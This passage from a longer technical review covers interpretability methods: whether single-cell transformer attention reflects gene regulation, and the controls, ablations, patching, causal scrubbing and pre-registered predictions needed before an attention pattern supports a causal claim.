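The OV side of the answer-selection head plausibly needs many dimensions because the head copies many kinds of content. It is less clear how many the QK side needs. If each of ten query features must match its own key feature and no other, W_QK needs a rank of at least ten. But if the head attends to any content marked as relevant, one shared direction could be enough. Luger and colleagues found similar keys, which fits the second possibility, but they examined too few features to settle the question.

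The rank-one categories that Lee and colleagues found in Llama are compatible with high-rank heads. A head can contain several low-rank mechanisms that researchers understand and still need many more dimensions for everything else it does.

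## Reading gene regulation from attention in single-cell models

Experiments have established many cases in which one gene controls another, so biologists who train transformers on cells have an outside record of what the attention heads ought to link, which Luger and colleagues lacked for Haiku. Some researchers use attention maps to look for more cases of one gene controlling another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this practice on two models.

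### Cells as texts

The cells in a body carry nearly the same genes but use them to different degrees. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this use, called expression, by counting RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A gene regulatory network is the set of links between transcription factors and the genes they regulate.

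Geneformer and scGPT treat a cell as a text and its genes as tokens. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, without the amounts, while scGPT receives each gene's identity and a measured value. Both learn by predicting hidden parts of a cell from the rest. Geneformer's developers first trained it on about 30 million cells, according to *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, and scGPT's training set was about as large.

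Because each token is a gene, an attention map has a row and a column for every gene, like a table of regulatory links. *Advancing bioinformatics with large language models*, a review, gives the usual rationale that the map reflects which genes a gene attends to and which attend to it. This is partly reasonable, because if gene A raises gene B, the level of A helps predict B when B is hidden, so a head may learn to attend from B to A. But genes that B controls, and other genes that A controls, would also help predict B. Training on undisturbed cells therefore does little to make the model favor regulators over other correlated genes.

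### The case for the practice

Perhaps the strongest published case for reading gene regulation from attention is *scPRINT*, a transformer designed for this purpose. Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 50 million cells and reported that it inferred gene networks better than existing methods.

*Central Dogma Transformer II* compares attention with experiment more directly. It ranked 2,361 genes by the attention they received from the transcription factor gene GFI1B, and again by how much they changed when experimenters perturbed GFI1B. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes, compared with about four expected by chance. The survey *Foundation models in omics research* also says that researchers can infer regulatory networks by interpreting attention weights.

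### What the stress test compared

Kendiukhov wrote the study alone, released it as a preprint and summarised it in a forum post. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared. The study contains 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, but only 95 of the tests produced a p-value, and several analyses scored gene pairs by correlation instead of attention. Two of its four cell types, T cells and neurons, supplied only seven usable perturbations each. Most of the evidence comes from K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line.

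To extract a network, Kendiukhov pooled the attention weights for each ordered pair of genes over many cells, which gave one score per pair. The preprint compares these scores with two kinds of evidence:

- **Databases.** TRRUST and DoRothEA list known transcription factors and their targets, and STRING lists proteins that interact.
- **Perturbation experiments.** Experimenters used CRISPR to silence or activate one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. The main dataset has over 640,000 K562 cells and 2,024 silenced genes.

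The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a gene that responded gets a higher score than one that did not. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. This tests whether attention predicts the effects of silencing a gene, including indirect ones. If A controls B and B controls C, silencing A can change C without any direct link between A and C.

### Predicting the response without knowing the cause

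For comparison, Kendiukhov ranked the same genes by their correlation with the silenced gene and by three properties of the responding gene alone: its average expression, its variance, and the share of cells in which sequencing missed it.

| Score used to rank genes (AUROC) | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the model | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
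| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change after adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 figure for attention comes from layer 13 of Geneformer, which Kendiukhov had already chosen using brain data. The best layer reached 0.743, still far below the score for variance. In a smaller K562 dataset where experimenters activated genes, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 compared with 0.65).

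Variance can do this well even though it contains no information about which gene the experimenters silenced. Suppose a cell has 1,000 genes, of which 50 are volatile, meaning they change easily. Silencing some gene changes 28 others, 20 of them volatile. A list that always puts the 50 volatile genes first and otherwise orders genes at random has an AUROC of 0.84. An attention map can get a good score the same way if every other gene attends strongly to the volatile ones. The same columns would then have high values in every row, as at an attention sink, and no row would be specific to its regulator.

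This possibility also weakens the GFI1B result. The estimate that the lists would share four genes by chance assumes that every gene is equally likely to be on each list. Many of the highly ranked genes regulate cell division, and they may respond to many perturbations and receive attention from many genes. Comparing GFI1B's experimental results with the attention rows of unrelated genes would test this. *scPRINT*'s advantage over other network methods needs a similar check, since Kendiukhov did not test that model.

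Kendiukhov also compared each responding gene only with five others that had similar gene-level properties. Attention retained some information in this comparison, scoring 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1, but adding it to those properties still did not improve prediction. On this task, attention therefore added nothing measurable beyond simple statistics, though the maps may contain some biology.

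The preprint has no positive control to show that its tests can detect known causal links. This matters because some of its comparisons could not separate good methods from bad ones. On brain tissue, attention scored 0.524 against the databases, about the same as GENIE3 (0.523) and GRNBoost2 (0.526), which are built to infer networks.

### Adding more cells

Kendiukhov examined scGPT models of three sizes on kidney cells, with three random seeds per size, and kept the 100 highest-scoring targets for every gene. Going from 200 to 1,000 cells reduced the overlap with TRRUST in all nine cases, and going to 3,000 reduced it further in seven, even though more data should make a network more accurate.

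These overlaps were tiny because TRRUST contained only 51 of the 3.7 million possible pairs. The full ranking showed the opposite trend, with AUROC rising from 0.858 with 200 cells to 0.925 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 3,000. If a true target moves from 274th to 127th place among 1,930 genes, the ranking has improved, but the target is still outside the top 100. So the reported failure applies to the short lists that a biologist might test in the laboratory, not to the full ranking.

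Kendiukhov suggests that pooling different kinds of cell dilutes links that exist in only one kind, and proposes clustering the cells and scoring each cluster separately. The main text reports up to a 1.85-fold improvement from this on brain tissue, but the supplement lists the same figure for synthetic data. On Geneformer's attention maps from real brain cells, clustering raised the AUROC of one middle layer by 0.06 and did not improve the best layer.

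### Matching biology and using the match

All these comparisons test whether attention matches real gene regulation. They don't test whether the model uses the regulatory relationship to make predictions, and two hypothetical models show that either can be true without the other. In both, gene A regulates gene B, the model has to predict B from ten visible genes, and the researcher looks at one head's attention from B.

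| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from B to A | 0.9 | 0.1, the same as to every other gene |
| What the head reads at A | Nothing (the value is zero) | A's level |
| What the head reads elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the model predicts B | From gene C, through another head | From this head's output, multiplied by 10 |
| Effect of lowering only A in the input | None | The prediction for B falls |

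Model 1 has an attention map that a biologist would recognise, but the map does not affect its prediction. Model 2's prediction depends entirely on the regulator, but its attention map is uniform. A researcher who checked both maps against a database of known gene regulation would accept the first and reject the second.

Researchers can also investigate which genes a model uses without reading its attention. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of Geneformer's developers describes perturbing genes in the model's input to see which ones mattered. This pointed to a transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and experiments confirmed that the cells needed it to contract with force. Unlike an attention map, this result is evidence about the model's predictions, though a single success doesn't establish how often the method works.

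### Removing the heads that match regulation

To try to test whether Geneformer uses the regulatory information in its attention, Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matches TRRUST, ablated the best-matching heads by setting them to zero, and measured AUROC on the K562 perturbations again.

| Part of Geneformer removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| 10 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.704 |
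| 50 heads that best match TRRUST | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 8 | 0.699 |

Removing the TRRUST-matching heads caused no significant loss, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones. But the loss from removing 20 random heads was only 0.007, and removing 50 caused no significant loss, so the contrast may depend on which random heads were sampled.

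A more serious problem is that the AUROC measures how well attention scores extracted from the ablated model rank the genes that responded, rather than measuring Geneformer's own predictions. The intact model's AUROC equals the one for layer 13, which suggests that the attention scores came from that layer. If so, changes to later layers could not affect them, and neither could removing layer 13's feed-forward block, which acts after that layer's attention. This would explain why several interventions left the AUROC at exactly 0.704 and why removing an earlier block, in layer 8, lowered it. Heads that match TRRUST are probably concentrated in the later layers, where the match is strongest overall. Ablating them would then barely affect the AUROC, however much they contributed to the model's predictions.

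To confirm that the interventions in the preprint were strong enough to matter, Kendiukhov replaced the attention of selected heads with uniform attention and measured the change in the model's output logits. Doing this to TRRUST-matching heads changed the logits 23 times as much as doing it to the same number of random heads. This suggests that the matching heads are more important to Geneformer's computation, but the model may not be using them for regulation. Heads near the output may affect the logits more regardless of their function, so the comparison should use random heads from the same layers.

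A better experiment would remove the matching heads and measure how well Geneformer predicts hidden genes, especially the known targets of transcription factors. It would also have to remove heads in groups, because Kendiukhov found that the effects of patching components one at a time often do not add up to the effect of patching them together.

Kendiukhov also included the values by measuring how similar two genes' head outputs were. This similarity predicted perturbation responses worse than attention alone, with an AUROC of 0.587 at best. But two genes can receive similar outputs without either contributing to the other. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the attention weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value, would be closer to what a regulatory link requires.

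### Structure in the maps

The attention maps contain biological structure that varies with depth. The table gives the AUROC of Geneformer's attention in K562 cells against two of the databases.

| Layer | Protein interactions (STRING) | Regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Correlation, for comparison | 0.562 | 0.649 |

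Attention's agreement with protein interactions was greatest in the first layer, while its agreement with gene regulation tended to increase with depth, though unevenly. Comparing these results with an untrained copy of Geneformer would help show how much of this pattern came from training.

Despite the preprint's title, co-expression accounts for little of attention's association with TRRUST, 97% of which remained after controlling for how similarly two genes are expressed. Controlling for each gene's own expression statistics weakened the association much more, reducing the AUROC in layer 13 from 0.66 to 0.54. The supplement accordingly restates the title's claim to say that attention captures real biological signals, including regulatory ones, but that these are redundant with gene-level properties for predicting perturbations.

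*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a later preprint by the same author, used learned dictionaries to examine the residual streams of both models rather than their attention. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biological categories, and SVD would have missed 99.8% of the features. However, in a test against perturbation data, only 3 of 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced feature responses specific to their known targets. The preprint takes this as evidence that the models represent pathways and co-expression but little causal regulation. It recommends including perturbation experiments in training, so that training rewards distinguishing a gene's regulators from genes that merely vary with it.

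## Tests needed before a pattern supports a causal claim

An intervention can still fail to test the intended claim, as happened when Kendiukhov removed heads from Geneformer. A useful test distinguishes a claim from its most likely alternative explanation, which differs for attention maps, low-rank summaries and clusters.

| Evidence | What it shows | Leading rival explanation | Test that separates them |
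|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Where a head reads from on these inputs | What the head reads there has no effect on the answer | Change the attention, keep the values fixed and measure the prediction |
| Low-rank summary | Which directions hold most of the variance | The model relies on small directions that the summary drops | Run the model with the summary in place, including on new kinds of input |
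| Clusters | Which vectors are close under the chosen measure | The architecture or the measure produces the groups | Compare with an untrained copy, then replace each vector with its cluster's centre and measure the prediction |

A causal claim usually needs several tests, because each one catches a different mistake.

### Controls

A control repeats the measurement in a setting where the proposed explanation can't be true. Common controls are an untrained copy of the model, swaps along random directions, and a simple baseline such as the variance of a gene.

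If a pattern passes these controls, a researcher can say that training produced it, that the chosen directions matter more than random ones, or that attention adds to the baseline. Only the random-direction control changes the model, so the other two cannot show that the model uses the pattern.

Skipping controls has misled researchers before. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods of highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision gave similar results whether or not the classifier had been trained. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite similar evidence that automated scores for descriptions of language model features can be high even on random structure.

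The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. The scan covered thousands of locations, and some passed the statistical test by chance. Searching a model for attention heads that show a pattern carries the same risk. If chance alone produces the pattern in 5% of heads, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads will show it. A researcher can guard against this by choosing the head on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

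### Removing parts and copying them

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary, and patching its activations from a successful run into a failed one tests whether it is sufficient in that setting. The two tests can give opposite results for the same head, for example when another head also affects the answer.

| How the heads combine | Removing A from the good run | Copying A into the bad run |
|---|---|---|
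| Either head is enough | The answer stays right | The answer becomes right |
| Both heads are needed | The answer becomes wrong | The answer stays wrong |

A researcher who used only ablation would miss head A in the first row, and one who used only patching would miss it in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend testing in both directions, and Joshi and colleagues endorse this recommendation.

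Kadem and Zheng describe three criteria that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020 for judging whether an explanation is faithful. Removing the parts identified as important should hurt performance, removing the other parts should not, and two models that behave identically should have the same explanation. The first two criteria assume that removing one part has the same effect whether or not another is present, which is false in both rows of the table. The third does not suit claims about mechanism. Wen and colleagues' bracket models made nearly the same predictions with different attention, so correct accounts of how they work should differ too.

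Running the model with a low-rank or clustered summary in place of the original vectors also tests whether the summary is sufficient, but only for the inputs tried. The generalisation gaps that Friedman and colleagues found are the reason to repeat the run on harder and less familiar inputs.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the researcher has found enough parts, but not whether their explanation of those parts is right. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in a 2022 forum post, also tests the explanation. The researcher states which parts matter and which property of the input each one depends on, then replaces every internal value with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis.

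For example, one hypothesis is that a model predicts "are" after "The pilots near the gate" because one head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, and that nothing else at that position affects the prediction.

1. Replace the head's output with its output on another prompt that has a plural subject, such as "The dogs behind the fence".
2. Replace the output of every other head at the last position with its output on a prompt chosen at random, such as "The letter from the editors".
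3. Run the rest of the model and record the loss, which measures how bad the prediction is.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't change the model's average loss. Suppose that loss is originally 0.2 and rises to 0.7 when the predictions are shuffled between prompts. A loss of 0.3 after the replacements then recovers (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 80%, of the model's performance.

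Ordinary ablation does not include the first replacement. If the head carries the identity of the noun, and later layers look up its number, swapping "pilots" for "dogs" would cause no errors. But if the head carries the noun's position, the swap would cause errors whenever the subjects are in different places in the two prompts.

A high score means that the properties named in the hypothesis are enough to explain the behaviour on that set of prompts, but the hypothesis may still be uninformative. The claim that every detail of the input matters to every head scores 100%, because it leaves nothing to replace. A high score is therefore impressive only if, under the hypothesis, much of the model is irrelevant. A low score is also ambiguous, because combining values from unrelated texts can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

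### Predictions made before the test

A researcher who has already seen the results can usually find an explanation that fits them. Writing down the expected effect on new inputs, and its size, before testing prevents this. For example, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would lead GPT-2 small to make mistakes. A prediction is most informative when a rival explanation implies a different result.

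A successful prediction supports extending the claim to the kind of input tested. A failed prediction can be just as useful. For example, testing other years showed the limits of the feature labels for one head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Unnatural values

Setting a head's output to zero can break a model for reasons unrelated to the head's supposed function. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every text. Another component adds 1 if the subject is plural and subtracts 1 if it is singular, and the model predicts "are" when the total is above 10 and "is" otherwise. With the head's output set to zero, the totals are 1 and −1, so the model always predicts "is". Accuracy on a balanced set of prompts falls from 100% to 50%, although the head carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

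Mean ablation would replace the head's output with 10 and leave the accuracy at 100%. But the mean can also be a value the head never produces. For example, a head that outputs 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0. Resample ablation uses an output the head produced on another text, though that output may never occur alongside the other values the model computes for the current text. If the three kinds of ablation disagree, the results depend on the choice of intervention, and the researcher can't yet conclude much about the head.

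### Effects that don't add up

Testing heads one at a time assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. This assumption can fail because of self-repair, in which other heads change their output when one is removed, or because of the choice of measure.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that records which name comes first in an IOI prompt. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping values along it changes the model's answer, and measured interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the answer expected for the other name order. Each single head in layer 8 scored 0%, but the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two that Wang and colleagues had identified in this layer, scored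 less than 20% together, even though leaving out either one lowered accuracy more than leaving out any other head.

The researchers conclude that the heads carry the signal jointly. However, part of the contrast comes from counting only changed answers. If the model prefers the right name by 3.5 logits and swapping any one head lowers this by 1.2, the answer stays the same. Swapping two heads lowers the difference to 1.1, and swapping three lowers it to −0.1, which changes the answer. The scores for one, two and three heads would then be 0%, 0% and 100%, even though the logit effects are exactly additive. Reporting the logit difference alongside changed answers helps to separate a real interaction from a threshold effect.

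### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it can create an effect that the component doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher takes a vector a from one run and changes the vector b in another run to

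b + (v·a − v·b) v

which gives b the same amount of v as a has and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

Two dimensions are enough to produce the illusion. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (−1, 0). The first coordinate differs between the two prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second coordinate, which is 0 on every prompt. The dot products of a and b with the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching along v adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to b.

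| Patch from a into b | Resulting vector | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the input that later layers use. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, the second affects the output, and patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first to change the second. A search for directions that change the answer would therefore pick the diagonal. But replacing the whole vector has no effect, so the model itself never passes the difference to the output this way.

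Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in the feed-forward block of layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little to the IOI task. The block has 3,072 internal values but writes to a residual stream of width 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output and patched along the rest. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream after that layer, keeping only the part that can affect the name movers' queries. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value over 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

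| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, while the feed-forward direction lost most of it. A search could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, so finding one is little evidence of what the block learned. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information passing through a position must cross, and supporting the result with other evidence.

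### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu and colleagues, who helped develop the search method, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that it is normal for a network's vectors to differ between prompts in ways that later layers ignore. To show that the test is too strict, they use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes from the third value.

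Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Wu and colleagues then remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that patching along this vector gives only 1.8. A direction that everyone agrees is faithful would then lose 80% of its effect and count as an illusion.

The calculation leaves the remaining vector at a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. At length 1, the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, and the faithful direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The illusory direction, which mixes the first two hidden values, also passes. The network has a single output, so only one direction is readable, and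 the readable parts of the faithful and illusory directions point the same way. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works, and the case for the test depends on larger components such as GPT-2's feed-forward block.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that removes half of the logit difference is important, since three of them together would change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also report the illusion in a task about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in this task was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it could have been overfitted. This is a fair criticism of the factual task,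 but the IOI directions were tested on new names and templates.

There is also a deeper disagreement about how to describe the numbers in the two-dimensional example. Both diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), distinguish the prompts and affect the output, but their effects cancel exactly. One could say that the component contains two real signals rather than none. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description fits, but think it unlikely that every feed-forward block between two communicating heads contains such a pair. Under either description, the component as a whole contributes nothing, which is what matters for a claim about what normally drives the answer.

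### Several explanations that all pass

Competing hypotheses can all pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of its possible sub-networks, 85 gave every answer correctly on their own.

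They then labelled the neurons of each sub-network with logic gates consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per sub-network. This can happen, for example, when a single neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs.

| Inputs | Neuron | "On" if above 0.5 | "On" if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

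With the lower threshold, the neuron computes OR. With the higher one, it computes AND. Its activity alone doesn't favour either label.

Interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network used. Starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR, the researchers looked for places in the network where swapping a neuron's values always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159, with at least one perfect match for each algorithm. In further networks, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and none of these networks had exactly one.

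These figures probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four inputs (plus some added noise), so there are few ways to catch a wrong explanation, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. When the researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They did not test transformers, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

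Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. For claims about mechanism, their result is a reason to write "a circuit that reproduces the behaviour" instead of "the circuit", and to look for an input or intervention for which the surviving explanations imply different results.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

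Joshi and colleagues sort claims like these using the three levels of causal questions described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

| Level | Question about a head | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does its attention vary with the answer? | Attention maps, PCA, clusters, classifiers trained on internal vectors |
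| Intervention | Does changing the head change the answers on these prompts? | Ablation, patching |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular answer have been different if the head had behaved differently? | An intervention on the same run, with a stated account of what else stays fixed |

The second and third levels can differ because researchers usually average over prompts. If removing a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average effect is zero, although the head affects the logit difference on every prompt. On this view, the claim that a head was necessary for a given answer is counterfactual, and an average can't establish it.

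A researcher can test simple counterfactual claims about heads by rerunning the same prompt with one head changed and reading off the new answer, because a transformer's calculation is fully known and can be repeated exactly. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about these claims when they say that counterfactual claims are mostly unverifiable with present methods. They think so because patching doesn't come with a model of how the rest of the system would have responded. The researcher does have to decide what to hold fixed. When a name mover in GPT-2 is removed, the researcher can let the backup heads respond or freeze them, and this choice changes the conclusion about whether the name mover was necessary. Counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the model would have output if it had "represented" a plural subject, are harder to test because someone first has to establish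 which internal values stand for the concept.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical case is a paper that describes a patching result as finding "the circuit". The figure depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the researchers attribute it to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

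### What benchmarks measure

Recent benchmarks compare methods for finding circuits on shared models and tasks. *MIB* (2025) found that attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Attribution methods estimate the effect of every component at once, typically from gradients, instead of patching each in turn. Mask optimisation trains a value for each component that determines how much of it to keep, much as Ahmad and colleagues did for singular directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose measured effect was unstable.

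These results are useful for choosing a method, but *MIB* scores a circuit by how faithfully it reproduces the full model's behaviour, and many circuits can do that equally well, as with the XOR networks. A stronger check is to test the method on models with known, built-in circuits, such as the small transformers in InterpBench.

Benchmarks have also focused on locating circuits rather than explaining what their parts do, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out. The paper uses InterpBench to build what it calls the first benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits. A good score for locating heads therefore does not support a claim like "this head resolves the pronoun".

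### One claim taken through the tests

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that some of BERT's attention heads link pronouns to their antecedents, the nouns they stand for, such as "her" to "lawyer". Kadem and Zheng count this among the patterns that encouraged people to read attention as explanation. Suppose a researcher finds such a head in a model that generates text and claims, "this head resolves the pronoun because it attends to the antecedent".

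Testing the claim requires prompts on which the antecedent affects the answer. One pair is "Anna phoned Paul because she was late. The person who was late was" and the same text with "he". The model should continue with "Anna" after the "she" version and "Paul" after the "he" version. Half of the prompts should put the man's name first, because otherwise a head that always attends to the first name would attend to the correct name on every prompt with "she".

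| Test | If the result supports the claim | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Record attention from the pronoun, on prompts not used to choose the head | The head's attention follows the antecedent on these prompts | The head may track word order, or its selection was luck |
| Repeat with an untrained copy and a first-name rule | Training produced the pattern, and word order doesn't explain it | The pattern is no evidence that the model learned to link pronouns |
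| Replace the head's output at the pronoun with its output on other prompts | The head's output matters to the answer, even with other heads free to respond | The model doesn't use the head here, or other heads replace it; freeze them and repeat |
| Swap only the head's attention between "she" and "he" | Which name the head attends to affects the answer | The head may matter, but not because of where it attends |
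| Scrub everything except who the antecedent is | The antecedent's identity is enough to explain what the head contributes | The head passes on something else, such as the name's position |
| Replace the head with a rule, "attend to the name of matching gender", and try longer texts and three names | The rule describes the head on those inputs too | The claim holds only for short prompts with two names |
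| Predict in advance what happens with two women's names | The account extends to a case that gender can't settle | The head matches gender, and calling this pronoun resolution goes too far |

The attention swap tests the "because" in the claim. It is unusually clean with these prompts, since the two versions are identical up to the pronoun. With a causal mask, the values at "Anna" and "Paul" can't depend on later tokens, so they are the same in both runs. Copying the head's attention weights from the "she" run into the "he" run therefore changes which name the head attends to, but not the values at either name.

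Suppose that the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul" is 3 with "she" and −3 with "he". If the swap raises the difference with "he" from −3 to 1, this head's attention accounts for 4 of the 6 logits that separate the two cases, and the model's answer changes to "Anna". If the swap raises it only to −1.5, the head's attention accounts for a quarter of the gap, and the researcher has to look elsewhere for the rest. If the same swap in other heads of that layer has an equally large effect, the effect is not specific to this head.

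For the last test, the researcher might use "Anna phoned Maria because she was late" and predict that moving the head's attention from one name to the other will change the answer to match. A head that only matches gender would divide its attention between the two women, but forcing its attention onto one of them might still change the answer. The researcher should therefore also predict where the head will attend without intervention when the sentence makes clear who "she" is, as in "Anna thanked Maria because she had received a gift".

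If every result is favourable, the researcher can write that the head's attention to the antecedent causes about two thirds of the difference between the two answers, in this model and on texts like those tested. "This head resolves the pronoun" would still be too strong, because other parts of the model cause the remaining third, and earlier computation had to determine which name the head attends to.
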